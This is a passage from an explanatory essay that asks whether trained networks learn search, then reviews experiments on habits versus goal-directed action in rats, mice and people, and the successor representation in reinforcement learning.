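Vendrov's main objection was that gradient descent favours a different kind of simplicity. Trainers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights rather than short descriptions. A single weight of 10 adds 100 to this sum, while a hundred slightly different weights of about 0.5 add only about 25 but take much longer to write down. Vendrov didn't dispute that training can favour generalising, and cited an experiment in which weight decay slowly replaced a network's memorised answers with a general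 method, but he denied that this makes the result a short program, let alone a search.

Bushnaq said he had some mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are roughly equivalent. The fewer independent features a network uses, and the smaller they are, the wider the range of weights that work about equally well. He thought weight decay might amount to a penalty on passing information between parts of a network, and such a penalty should favour networks with fewer features. He wasn't sure that this was the same as description length, but he thought it looked like a measure of complexity. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if the two kinds of simplicity did exert roughly the same pressure.

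*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends this by connecting a theory of how networks learn with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. It derives a limit on prediction errors that also holds for inputs unlike the training data. The result applies to an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of a network by how well they fit the evidence, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through those settings. The result therefore makes a preference for compactness more plausible but does not establish it for gradient descent.

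### Search against short rules

Even if training does favour compact policies, it would favour search only where a search procedure is shorter than the alternatives, which depends on the size and regularity of the problem. Suppose a search procedure takes 2,000 bits to write down and the agent must also store a list of roads. If the places are numbered around a ring, the agent could instead work out the distance to the goal in both directions and take the shorter route. Suppose this rule takes 200 bits.

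| Bits needed | Ring of 5 places | Ring of 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| Table with one turn for each start and goal | 20 | 999,000 |
| Search procedure and list of roads | 2,030 | 22,000 |
| Rule that compares the two distances | 200 | 200 |

The table is by far the most compact policy on the small ring. On the large ring, the simple rule is the most compact, though search is still much more compact than the table. Hubinger and colleagues mainly compare search with memorising the right output for every input, so their argument leaves out this kind of rule. Search is more likely to be the most compact policy when the roads form an irregular network, because then no short rule gives the right turns. Search also has an advantage if the map keeps changing, since the agent can keep the 2,000-bit procedure and replace only the map.

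Vendrov expects trained networks to contain something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He gives AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level, as a likely example. He thinks it very unlikely that AlphaStar evaluates many possibilities before choosing an action. Training could select such a bundle even if it were far longer than a search procedure, provided that training favors policies that need little computation to run over policies that are short.

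### The cost of searching

Description length ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. He thinks people expect search to emerge partly because human programmers like short programs, which save programmers time but take longer to run.

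A trained network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each response. Vendrov describes one with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If judging a chess position took a million operations, the network's 5 billion would be enough to judge at most 5,000 positions. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 positions two moves ahead and 27,000 three moves ahead, so the network couldn't judge every position three moves ahead. The same operations could instead run a better set of heuristics. Rohin Shah similarly argued that training selects very strongly for efficient computation and that search is inefficient compared with heuristics.

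Wentworth replied that both were thinking of brute-force search, which a planner can largely avoid by relaxing problems and splitting them into parts. This partly persuaded Vendrov, who called general methods for producing heuristics "a strong argument" for expecting something like A* inside trained systems and said his view had shifted substantially in that direction.

Search can therefore use a lot of computation, as long as it improves the agent's choices more than the same computation would if used to improve its stored responses. The gain can vary widely. When Opryshko and colleagues added a planner to maze policies, it greatly helped a policy that had learned only from short trips, but hardly helped one that had also learned from long trips.

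An agent can also spread a search over many actions instead of fitting it into one response. The proof in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that moves through a branching tree, trying branches and backing up until it reaches a goal. This is good evidence that training can produce search in the right setting. However, a wall follower in a loop-free maze also explores one branch after another and turns back at dead ends. Learning to explore this way is different from learning to plan a route before setting off.

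### Reusing one procedure for many goals

A system could satisfy all these conditions and still search for only one thing. Wentworth argues that its search would be retargetable because search is recursive. On the trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, one procedure that accepts any destination takes less space to store than a separate procedure for each place on the way.

Vendrov thought this was an even stronger reason to expect something like A*, but only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per output. If a search procedure took a million weights and had to call itself three levels deep, a recurrent network could store it once, while a transformer would need three copies, totalling 3 million weights. Each copy could then specialise in its own level, so the pressure towards a single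 general procedure would be weaker. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can reuse its weights, because the whole network runs again for each new word.

The subproblems also have to resemble the main problem. Finding a way to Sacramento is like finding a way to Seattle, so one procedure can do both. But a cook planning a dinner has to choose dishes, buy ingredients and time the oven, and three specialised methods might be quicker than one general method. A general procedure is more useful when the agent can't foresee which subproblems will come up.

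Evolution may favour compact, reusable procedures more than gradient descent does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. Vendrov accepts that this *genomic bottleneck* selects for short descriptions, while gradient descent can set every weight in a network directly. Brains are also recurrent, meaning that signals pass through the same neurons repeatedly.

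Another commenter thought Vendrov overstated the bottleneck's importance, and that people evolved to search because searching is so useful. Vendrov replied that humans differ from other species mainly because of culture. People use language and imitation to accumulate knowledge over generations, so an individual doesn't have to be especially good at planning. Imitation explains how a good method spreads, but not how somebody first found it, whether by planning or by accident.

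## Goal-directed action and habit in animals and people

Evolution can give an animal a routine that looks planned. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow as food for her young, and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that if he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

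Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself found another colony whose wasps took the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and each time she skipped the inspection after four to seven repeats. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different spots. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

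A wasp that keeps repeating the visit may also need to. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought that going back in helped stop the prey from getting stuck. A wasp that stops repeating the visit isn't necessarily planning, because she could be following a stored rule such as "after several failures, skip the inspection".

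### Belief and desire

Moving the cricket changes the wasp's situation, but it doesn't change what her actions achieve or how much she wants the result. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a standard they had proposed in 1990, which concerns exactly these two things. They would explain an animal's action by its thoughts only if experiments show that the action depends on both:

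- a belief that the action causes a certain outcome
- a desire for that outcome.

Psychologists call such an action *goal-directed*. They call a response a *habit* if a cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. For example, someone who switches on the kettle to make tea will leave it alone if the power is off or if they don't want tea. Someone who does it out of habit on entering the kitchen may reach for the switch in either case.

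The belief is a small piece of a world model, and the desire is a goal. Heyes and Dickinson argue that experimenters have to test for beliefs and desires in unusual situations, because evolution has fitted animals so well to their normal surroundings that even an unthinking response looks rational there. Similarly, the two agents on the ring were hard to tell apart until a road closed.

An animal can fail the test even when its behavior is goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, sees no change in how they work for a sugar solution, and concludes that they are acting out of habit. Rats do adjust to such a change, but only if they have previously consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat may want the reward but not know how valuable it is to a thirsty rat.

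### Making the reward worthless

*Outcome devaluation* tests the desire criterion. Adams and Dickinson reported the first version, which used food and illness, in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how it worked. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
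2. Away from the lever, let the rats eat some pellets and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Repeat this until they eat less of the pellets.
3. Give the rats the lever again, deliver no pellets, and count how often they press.

A second group of rats gets the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times, so the pellets keep their value.

Training comes first so that the rats learn what the lever does while the pellets are still good. The illness has to happen away from the lever, because a rat that fell ill after pressing might avoid the lever itself. No rat has ever pressed the lever and received a bad pellet, so to press less, a rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

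A simple calculation shows why the last step must deliver no pellets. Suppose a purely habitual rat has a pressing strength of 10, and each press moves this strength a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever follows. A good pellet is worth 10, while a bad pellet or no pellet is worth 0. If the test delivers pellets, then after seven presses the strength is still 10 in a rat that likes them, but about 4.8 in a rat that doesn't. The second rat learned from the bad pellets during the test, but it would look as if it had already known about them. If the test delivers nothing, both rats fall to about 4.8, so the groups don't differ. A difference between groups would then have to come from what the rats already knew. The second group is necessary because any rat presses less when the pellets stop coming.

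Adams and Dickinson found that the rats whose pellets had been followed by illness pressed the lever less than the others. This is good evidence that the rats pressed to get the pellets and not just because they saw the lever.

The rats in such experiments often don't stop pressing the lever altogether, and some researchers have taken the remaining presses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath (2019) advise caution in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, because a rat might press to find out whether the lever still gives nothing. It might also still like the food somewhat, since an animal can refuse to eat before the experimenter has finished making the food repulsive.

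### Two actions in the same rat

Rats made ill after eating a food may need to taste it again before they work less to get it. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose, then made them ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness pressed less in the test. But Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a devalued food without tasting it again.

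Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because some actions come closer to the reward than others. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order, and half the rats pressed the lever first. After a single session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats received the injection immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. The next day, in a test without rewards, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action showed no such difference.

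In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill right after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues think the first action depends on what the rat has learned the sucrose is worth, while the second responds more directly to signals connected with the reward. An experimenter who measured only the first action, in rats that hadn't tasted the sucrose again, could easily have mistaken it for a habit. The second action passes the test more easily, but its sensitivity might not come from the belief and desire that Heyes and Dickinson require.

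### What more training does

With enough practice, rats can keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Dickinson and his colleagues were the first to show this effect of *overtraining*, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens the link between the cue and the response, until the sight of the lever is enough to make the rat press.

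Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits only indirectly, because an overtrained rat presses so steadily that it no longer notices that more presses bring more food. Some reward schedules make this link hard to notice from the start. If a machine makes a pellet available every 30 seconds on average and releases it at the next press, a rat gets about two pellets a minute whether it presses 20 or 40 times a minute. If the machine instead rewards one press in 20 on average, the faster rat gets twice as much food. Dickinson reported that a weak link between effort and reward favours habits even after little training.

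The results since then have been mixed. Eder and Dignath describe rats that were trained extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, and still worked less for whichever food the experimenter had devalued. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats earned alcohol on a schedule that depended on how many times they pressed. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less if they had already had alcohol that day than if they had had sucrose. This fits Dickinson's explanation, because pressing faster still brought more alcohol. But some rats became more sensitive to this effect over time and others less.

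Other experiments don't fit a simple progression from goal to habit. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight training sessions but sensitive after 16. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon lost that sensitivity, perhaps because the moving lever was a conspicuous cue. So the number of training sessions is a poor guide to whether an action is a habit, unless one also knows the type of training.

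### Changing what the action does

*Contingency degradation* tests the belief criterion. The reward stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter weakens or reverses the connection between the action and the reward. A common measure of that connection is

ΔP = P(reward after the action) − P(reward without the action)

If pressing brings food 60% of the time and not pressing never does, ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter then delivers food just as often when the animal doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero and the animal no longer has a reason to press. When not pressing brings more food than pressing, ΔP is negative. In the most extreme version, called *omission*, pressing cancels or delays food that would otherwise arrive.

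Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. The pigeon pecked at the signal, as pigeons typically do. The experimenter then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. After a while the signal no longer seemed to predict food, so the pigeon stopped pecking and the food came back. The signal then reliably predicted food again, so the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

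Heyes and Dickinson were replying to critics who had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably keep believing that approaching food works, since it still gets some. But then the food that arrives when the pigeon holds back should teach it to keep holding back. Instead, getting food this way starts it pecking again. This is better evidence against a belief about what pecking does than a count of mistakes, because a rational animal with too little information could also make mistakes.

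In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on 27 mice. A frame held each mouse's head still so researchers could later use the same set-up to record individual brain cells as a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, which became available every 30 seconds on average. One group trained on this schedule for two days and the other for seven.

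On one day of the devaluation test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. On another day it drank the other flavour, which made it just as full but left the reward attractive. After each drinking session, it had ten minutes with the lever, which gave no rewards. The mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the mice with seven days pressed about equally after either flavour.

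In the omission test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse that never pressed would have received about 180 drinks in the hour-long session. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks.

In some of the overtrained mice, the researchers also suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain involved in habits. These mice again adjusted to both changes. The devaluation had therefore probably worked, since the same free drink affected their pressing once this part of the brain was less active. The result also suggests that forming a habit doesn't erase the ability to act for a goal.

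### Overtraining people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of practice in people. Participants saw abstract pictures on a screen and pressed keys to earn two snacks. Sixteen people did this for one day and 15 for three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

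De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through practice five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Of these, 36 had 6 training trials and the other 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students. Those with more training were no more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist. Extra training also had no effect in a version with a loud noise instead of shocks, or in a different task with rewards.

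The last two experiments copied Tricomi's task as closely as possible and still found no effect. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Tricomi's. Tricomi's study had only 31 people, so its effect could easily have been a fluke or much smaller than it seemed.

Pool and colleagues then repeated the experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a brain scanner, as in the original. The scanner might have mattered because lying in one can be stressful, and stress may encourage habits. But in both studies the two groups reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts.

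When Pool and colleagues sorted the participants by their responses, they found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted to the devaluation, while a minority had adjusted a lot and brought the average down. Gera and colleagues found the same. Both teams concluded that the task created habits so effectively in a single day that two more days could add little.

### When devaluation fails

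*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less surprising explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They could save the snacks they earned during the test for later, and some may have thought that earning more would count as doing well. Others may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home. Some may have pressed the keys because they had nothing else to do.

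The earlier researchers had checked that participants liked the snack less after eating it, but they relied mainly on the group average. If ten people all rate a snack 8 out of 10 before eating it, and afterward five rate it 2 while the others still rate it 8, the average falls to 5. The devaluation looks effective even though half the group still has a good reason to press for the snack.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who hadn't learned which picture went with which outcome. Of the remaining 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss, so every further response for it would cost the participant money. Losing money is a much stronger reason to stop than feeling full, and it doesn't make the other outcome less attractive.

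Extra training again made no difference. But this time most people adjusted their responses to the new values, and there was no longer a large group who appeared to act out of habit. Devaluation had tended to work less well for those who kept responding for the devalued outcome, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, apparent habits were again associated with less effective devaluation.

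Vázquez-Millán and colleagues registered their prediction about training in advance, and it was correct. They also predicted that all the participants would form a single goal-directed cluster, but the best analysis still showed two. The reanalysis of the older data was not registered in advance, and some other trait, such as paying little attention, could make people both harder to influence and more prone to habits. Even so, failed devaluation explains the results better than the idea that one day of pressing keys creates a habit so strong that further practice can't strengthen it.

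Details of the procedure can change the result, as in a lemonade experiment that Eder and Dignath describe. Participants learned to press keys for red or yellow lemonade, and separately learned which symbols went with each. At first, seeing a symbol made them press more often for the matching drink. The experimenters then made one drink taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned after each block of trials, the bad-tasting drink's symbol no longer had any effect. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second.

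### Changing the odds for people

If people are hard to test because they may still want the reward, researchers could keep the reward the same and change what earns it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tried this. Participants could press a key once a second while a shape was on the screen. During training, a press had a 60% chance of earning coins, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance, but not pressing had a 90% chance. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would earn 108.

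In the first experiment, 50 people practised with one shape for 24 blocks and another for six, spread over three days. By the end of training, they pressed in about 90% of the available seconds for both shapes. In the test, this fell to 38% for the shape they had practised more and 36% for the other. The data were about seven times as likely if extra practice had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Together, the three experiments gave no evidence that overtraining made people less flexible.

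Many participants kept pressing part of the time, but this isn't good evidence of habit, because they gave widely differing answers when asked whether pressing produced or prevented the coins. Someone who hasn't noticed that the odds have changed has good reason to keep pressing. In this test a false belief can produce the same behaviour as a habit, just as a surviving desire for the outcome can in the devaluation test.

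### Acting in a hurry

People have habits outside the laboratory, so it would be odd if practice never created them. Perhaps it does, but people notice the unwanted response coming and stop it when they have time. Tricomi's task and its replications did not require participants to respond quickly.

In a *forced-response* experiment, the experimenter controls how long participants have to prepare by making them answer at a set moment. For instance, someone might practise pressing the left key for a star until it is automatic, then learn that the star now requires the right key. They may still press left if they have to answer almost at once, but press right if they have a little longer. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments by Hardwick and colleagues and others in which the same people responded habitually when they had to be quick and flexibly when they had more time.

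Giving people plenty of time to respond can therefore hide a habit, while rushing them can hide their ability to act for a goal. The errors don't mean that people have forgotten the new rule, because they use it correctly a moment later.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a mathematical model of when an animal should deliberate before acting. It assumes that habits are fast but adapt slowly, while goal-directed choice takes longer but is more accurate. Deliberation is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the choice is greater than the reward the animal forgoes while deliberating, which is the deliberation time multiplied by the average rate of reward.

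Suppose a rat has learned that one lever is worth 5 pellets and that another is worth either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The second is worth 4 on average, so the rat would choose the first. If it worked out the second lever's true value before choosing, it would switch half the time, when the value was 6, and gain one pellet. Thinking is therefore worth half a pellet on average. If the rat normally earns a tenth of a pellet per second, it should be willing to think for up to five seconds.

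After more training, the rat might know that the second lever is worth between 3.5 and 4.5 pellets, which is less than the stored value of 5 for the first. It has nothing to gain from thinking further, so it can just press the first lever. If an experimenter now poisons the pellets from that lever, the stored value stays at 5 until the rat has new experience of pressing it. The rat therefore presses the lever without stopping to think, even though it would refuse to eat the pellets.

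Keramati and colleagues' model also predicts that a choice between two equally good options stays sensitive to devaluation even after long training. If each lever is worth either 4.5 or 5.5 pellets, learning the true value of one still gains the rat a quarter of a pellet on average, because neither lever is clearly better. This could explain why the rats with two actions and two foods remained flexible. The model also fits the observation that rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and look from side to side before choosing, and do this much less after extensive training.

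The model assumes that the slow system has perfect information about the options, which real animals don't have. It also describes only how the two systems might share control if they exist, and doesn't show that they do.

### What a repeated response can mean

An animal or person acting out of habit would keep working for a devalued reward, but this behavior has other possible causes, and an experimenter can check for each.

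| Why the response continues | How to check |
|---|---|
| The cue triggers it | See whether it continues in someone who no longer wants the outcome and knows what the action does |
| The outcome is still attractive | Offer it to each individual and see who takes it |
| The response serves another goal, such as saving food for later | Remove that benefit, or make each response costly |
| The individual hasn't noticed a change in what the action does | Ask, or give more experience of the new odds |
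| There is too little time to choose | Repeat the test with more time |

If an agent stops taking an action after its outcome is devalued, this shows that the outcome's value affects the action. It doesn't prove that the agent plans, since the agent could store predictions of where its actions lead and only look up what each outcome is worth now. Researchers have also tried devaluation on language models, where the same caution applies.

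Each test result applies to a particular action and set of conditions, and the same individual can pass with one action and fail with another. For example, after long training on both a lever and a chain, rats have kept pressing the lever for a devalued food but pulled the chain less. Someone who tested only the lever would have underestimated what these rats could do.

Both kinds of control can also occur in a single stretch of behaviour. Eder and Dignath imagine a man, Tom, who has a beer every evening after getting home. He may reach for the can without caring how the beer tastes, and would do the same if his wife had bought the wrong brand. But he may sit down with a beer because he wants a relaxing evening. Spoiling the beer might not stop him from opening the fridge, but a call from work could change his plans before he got to the kitchen.

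## Stored predictions that look like planning

An animal that passes a devaluation test may only be looking up stored predictions of where its actions lead. Such an agent can adjust to a new reward immediately without searching for a plan.

### Values, steps and visits

Researchers in reinforcement learning sort agents by what they store. A *model-free* agent stores a value for each situation, or *state*. This value is the total reward the agent expects from that state onward. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the stored value of the new state, then moves the previous state's value part of the way toward that sum. A *model-based* agent stores where each action leads and how rewarding each state is, and uses this to calculate values when it has to choose. Many psychologists attribute habits to model-free learning and goal-directed action to model-based learning.

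Peter Dayan proposed something in between in 1993, the *successor representation*. It is a table, M, of how often the agent expects to visit each state s′ after starting from state s, if it goes on behaving as it has so far. The agent keeps the rewards, R, in a separate list. To value a state, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

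*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes M as a compiled version of a model. M gives an agent precomputed answers to a few questions about the future, whereas a model lets it answer almost any such question, given enough time.

Suppose state 1 leads through state 3 to state 5, which has a reward of 10, and state 2 leads through state 4 to state 6, which has a reward of 1. No other state has a reward. Here are the rows of M for the first four states, counting the starting state as one visit.

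| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

State 1 has one expected visit to 5, so its value is 1 × 10 = 10. State 2 has one expected visit to 6, so its value is 1.

Now the rewards at 5 and 6 swap, and the agent discovers this on trips that begin at 3 and 4. It corrects two numbers in its list of rewards and leaves M unchanged. The same sums now correctly give 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2. A model-free agent on the same trips would still have 10 stored for state 1, because it hasn't been back there.

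Suppose instead that the rewards stay where they were, but state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent again sees only these later steps, so it corrects rows 3 and 4 but not row 1. Because row 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, the agent values state 1 at 10 when it is worth 1. It correctly values state 3 at 1, yet doesn't apply that value to state 1, which leads only to state 3. A planner would get the right answer after either change, in this case by following the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 6.

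The agent updates a state's row only when it leaves that state. It moves the row towards one visit to the state itself plus the row of the next state. Row 1 therefore can't improve until the agent goes from 1 to 3 again.

In practice, M usually gives later visits less weight. If each step reduces a visit's weight by a tenth, the entry for state 5 in row 1 is 0.81 instead of 1. M also takes a lot of storage, a million entries for 1,000 states, but valuing a state takes only one pass along a row.

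### Testing people with the same two changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this contrast to test people. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began with the second stimulus. In one condition the rewards had swapped, and in the other the third stimuli had swapped but kept their rewards. Finally, participants said which of the two original starting stimuli they preferred. They had never seen either one lead to its new ending, so they had to combine what they had learned in the two phases.

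People did well above chance in both conditions, which a purely model-free learner could not do. They were still far from perfect, and they did slightly better when the rewards had changed than when the sequences had. Someone who relied only on M would have failed completely when the sequences changed, while a perfect planner would have made no mistakes in either condition. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions.

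The difference between the conditions was small and has other possible explanations. One that Momennejad and colleagues considered is a planner that learns about rewards faster than about steps. Suppose each observation moves its estimate of a reward 90% of the way to the observed value, but its estimate of where a step leads only 30% of the way. After seeing the swapped rewards once, it values state 1 at 1.9 and state 2 at 9.1, so its preference changes. After seeing the swapped steps once, it still assigns probability 0.7 to state 3 leading to state 5. It therefore values state 1 at 7.3 and state 2 at 3.7, and keeps its old preference even though it planned.

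Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, reproduced the difference with a neural network that has no table of expected visits. The network stores each event as a separate memory with its context, and retrieves the memories that best match the present situation. So although the human result rules out pure habit and flawless planning, it doesn't show that people use the successor representation.

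### A good place off the usual route

M depends on how the agent has behaved, and this causes another kind of mistake. Suppose state 2 also has a side exit to state 7, which has never held a reward. The agent has learned to go to state 4 instead and takes the side exit only once in 100 visits. Someone then puts a reward of 50 in state 7 and shows it to the agent there. The agent's value for state 2 becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49. It still prefers state 1, which has a value of 10, although it could get 50 by starting at state 2 and taking the side exit. Researchers call this test *policy revaluation*, because the new reward should change what the agent does along the way.

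In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated agents in small mazes to test which changes each could handle. The agent using the basic successor representation adapted to a new reward in a maze it had explored at random, but failed when a barrier appeared or when the new reward lay off its usual route. No adjustment of the learning rates or other settings fixed these failures.

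Russek and colleagues then tried two changes to the agent. One version stores single steps and rebuilds M from them before each choice. It gets past the barrier because a change to one step updates the whole table. But it assumes it will keep choosing as it did before, so it still misses a better reward off its usual route.

The other agent replays remembered steps while resting and uses them to update its table. During replay, it assumes it will take the best action given the current rewards. With 10,000 replayed steps after the change, it passed every test that a planner passes. With too little replay, it could adjust only to new rewards.

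In the example, replaying the step from 1 to 3 during the rest, after correcting row 3, would also correct row 1. The agent could then choose properly without thinking ahead, because it had already done much of the planning. Its final choice alone can't distinguish it from an agent that searches when it chooses. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest or filling it with a distracting task, which should hurt an agent that relies on replay. Time pressure during the choice should instead hurt an agent that searches then.

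### Drinkers in a virtual bar

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested all these changes on 520 people who drink alcohol. Half were high-risk drinkers according to a standard questionnaire. The researchers suspected that stored predictions might explain a subtle kind of habit in addiction that devaluation tests would miss.

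Half of each group collected drinks in a virtual bar, and the other half collected cash in a virtual apartment. Over 24 trials, each participant learned which of four paths through ten states was best. They then had nine trials that began partway along the paths, and in these trials a reward or a connection had changed. Finally, they chose a path from the original start five times, without seeing whether they were right. In a control condition, a reward changed but the best path stayed the same, which showed how often people switched paths without a reason to.

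The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task often adjusted when a reward changed, whether or not the place had held one before. When the connections changed, they switched paths no more often than in the control condition. They therefore appear to have relied on M. However, they also did well when the new reward lay off their usual route, where an agent that had learned M from its own choices should fail.

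Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have built M as if they would choose at random at every junction. In the example with the side exit, state 2 would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.5, and the agent would correctly prefer it to state 1. Such a table still gives wrong values when a later step changes. A planner that is slow to learn about steps would also produce the whole pattern.

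A version of the random-choice table fitted the data slightly better than the slow planner did, and adding some model-free learning improved the fit further. People chose in about 529 milliseconds after a change of connections, 576 after a change of reward, and 596 when the new reward was off the usual route. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner would have to do the same amount of calculation in each case. But people who hadn't taken in the new connections might also choose quickly. The researchers devised the random-choice explanation after seeing the results, and they accept that the data don't show whether it or the slow planner is the right explanation.

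High-risk drinkers did not rely on stored predictions more than low-risk drinkers did. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely on them less and to behave more like model-free learners. So the test setting can affect how much people appear to plan.

### Tolman's rats and latent learning

Psychologists used similar changes long before anyone wrote down these algorithms. In experiments by Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman, rats explored a maze for several days without finding food and showed little sign of learning the way to the end. Once the experimenters put food there, these rats learned the route faster than rats new to the maze. Tolman took this *latent learning* as evidence that rats form a *cognitive map*, an internal picture of how places connect.

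The result is good evidence that rats learn about a maze without being rewarded for it, but M can store this knowledge just as well as a map can. In Russek and colleagues' simulation, an agent explored a maze at random and then received a reward at one location, without travelling there from anywhere else. When it next started from the entrance, its stored predictions gave it the shortest route. A model-free agent failed, even when it could look one step ahead.

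Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the place where food would later appear, and removed others from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze, but the rats whose trips had ended at the future food site learned fastest.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) reproduced this effect with neural networks that learn a successor representation (*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*). Their agents explored a maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploratory trips had ended at the goal learned faster than those that had wandered throughout the maze or had not explored at all. The successor representation explains this difference because an agent that repeatedly ends up at a location learns to predict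 that it will go there.

This doesn't show that the rats had no map, because a planner that is still learning its map would also benefit from extra visits to the goal. Menezes and colleagues also gave the agents whose trips ended at a fixed place extra replays of being there, to imitate rats' confinement in the goal box. These replays may have contributed to the advantage.

An experiment by Sutherland and Linggard is similarly ambiguous. Rats had to swim to a hidden platform, and some had previously been placed on a platform in a different part of the pool. At first these rats took longer than rats that had never been in the pool, but they soon became faster. The slow start could be explained by stored predictions that lead to the wrong place, or by a sensible planner that remembers where the platform used to be.

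### Detours

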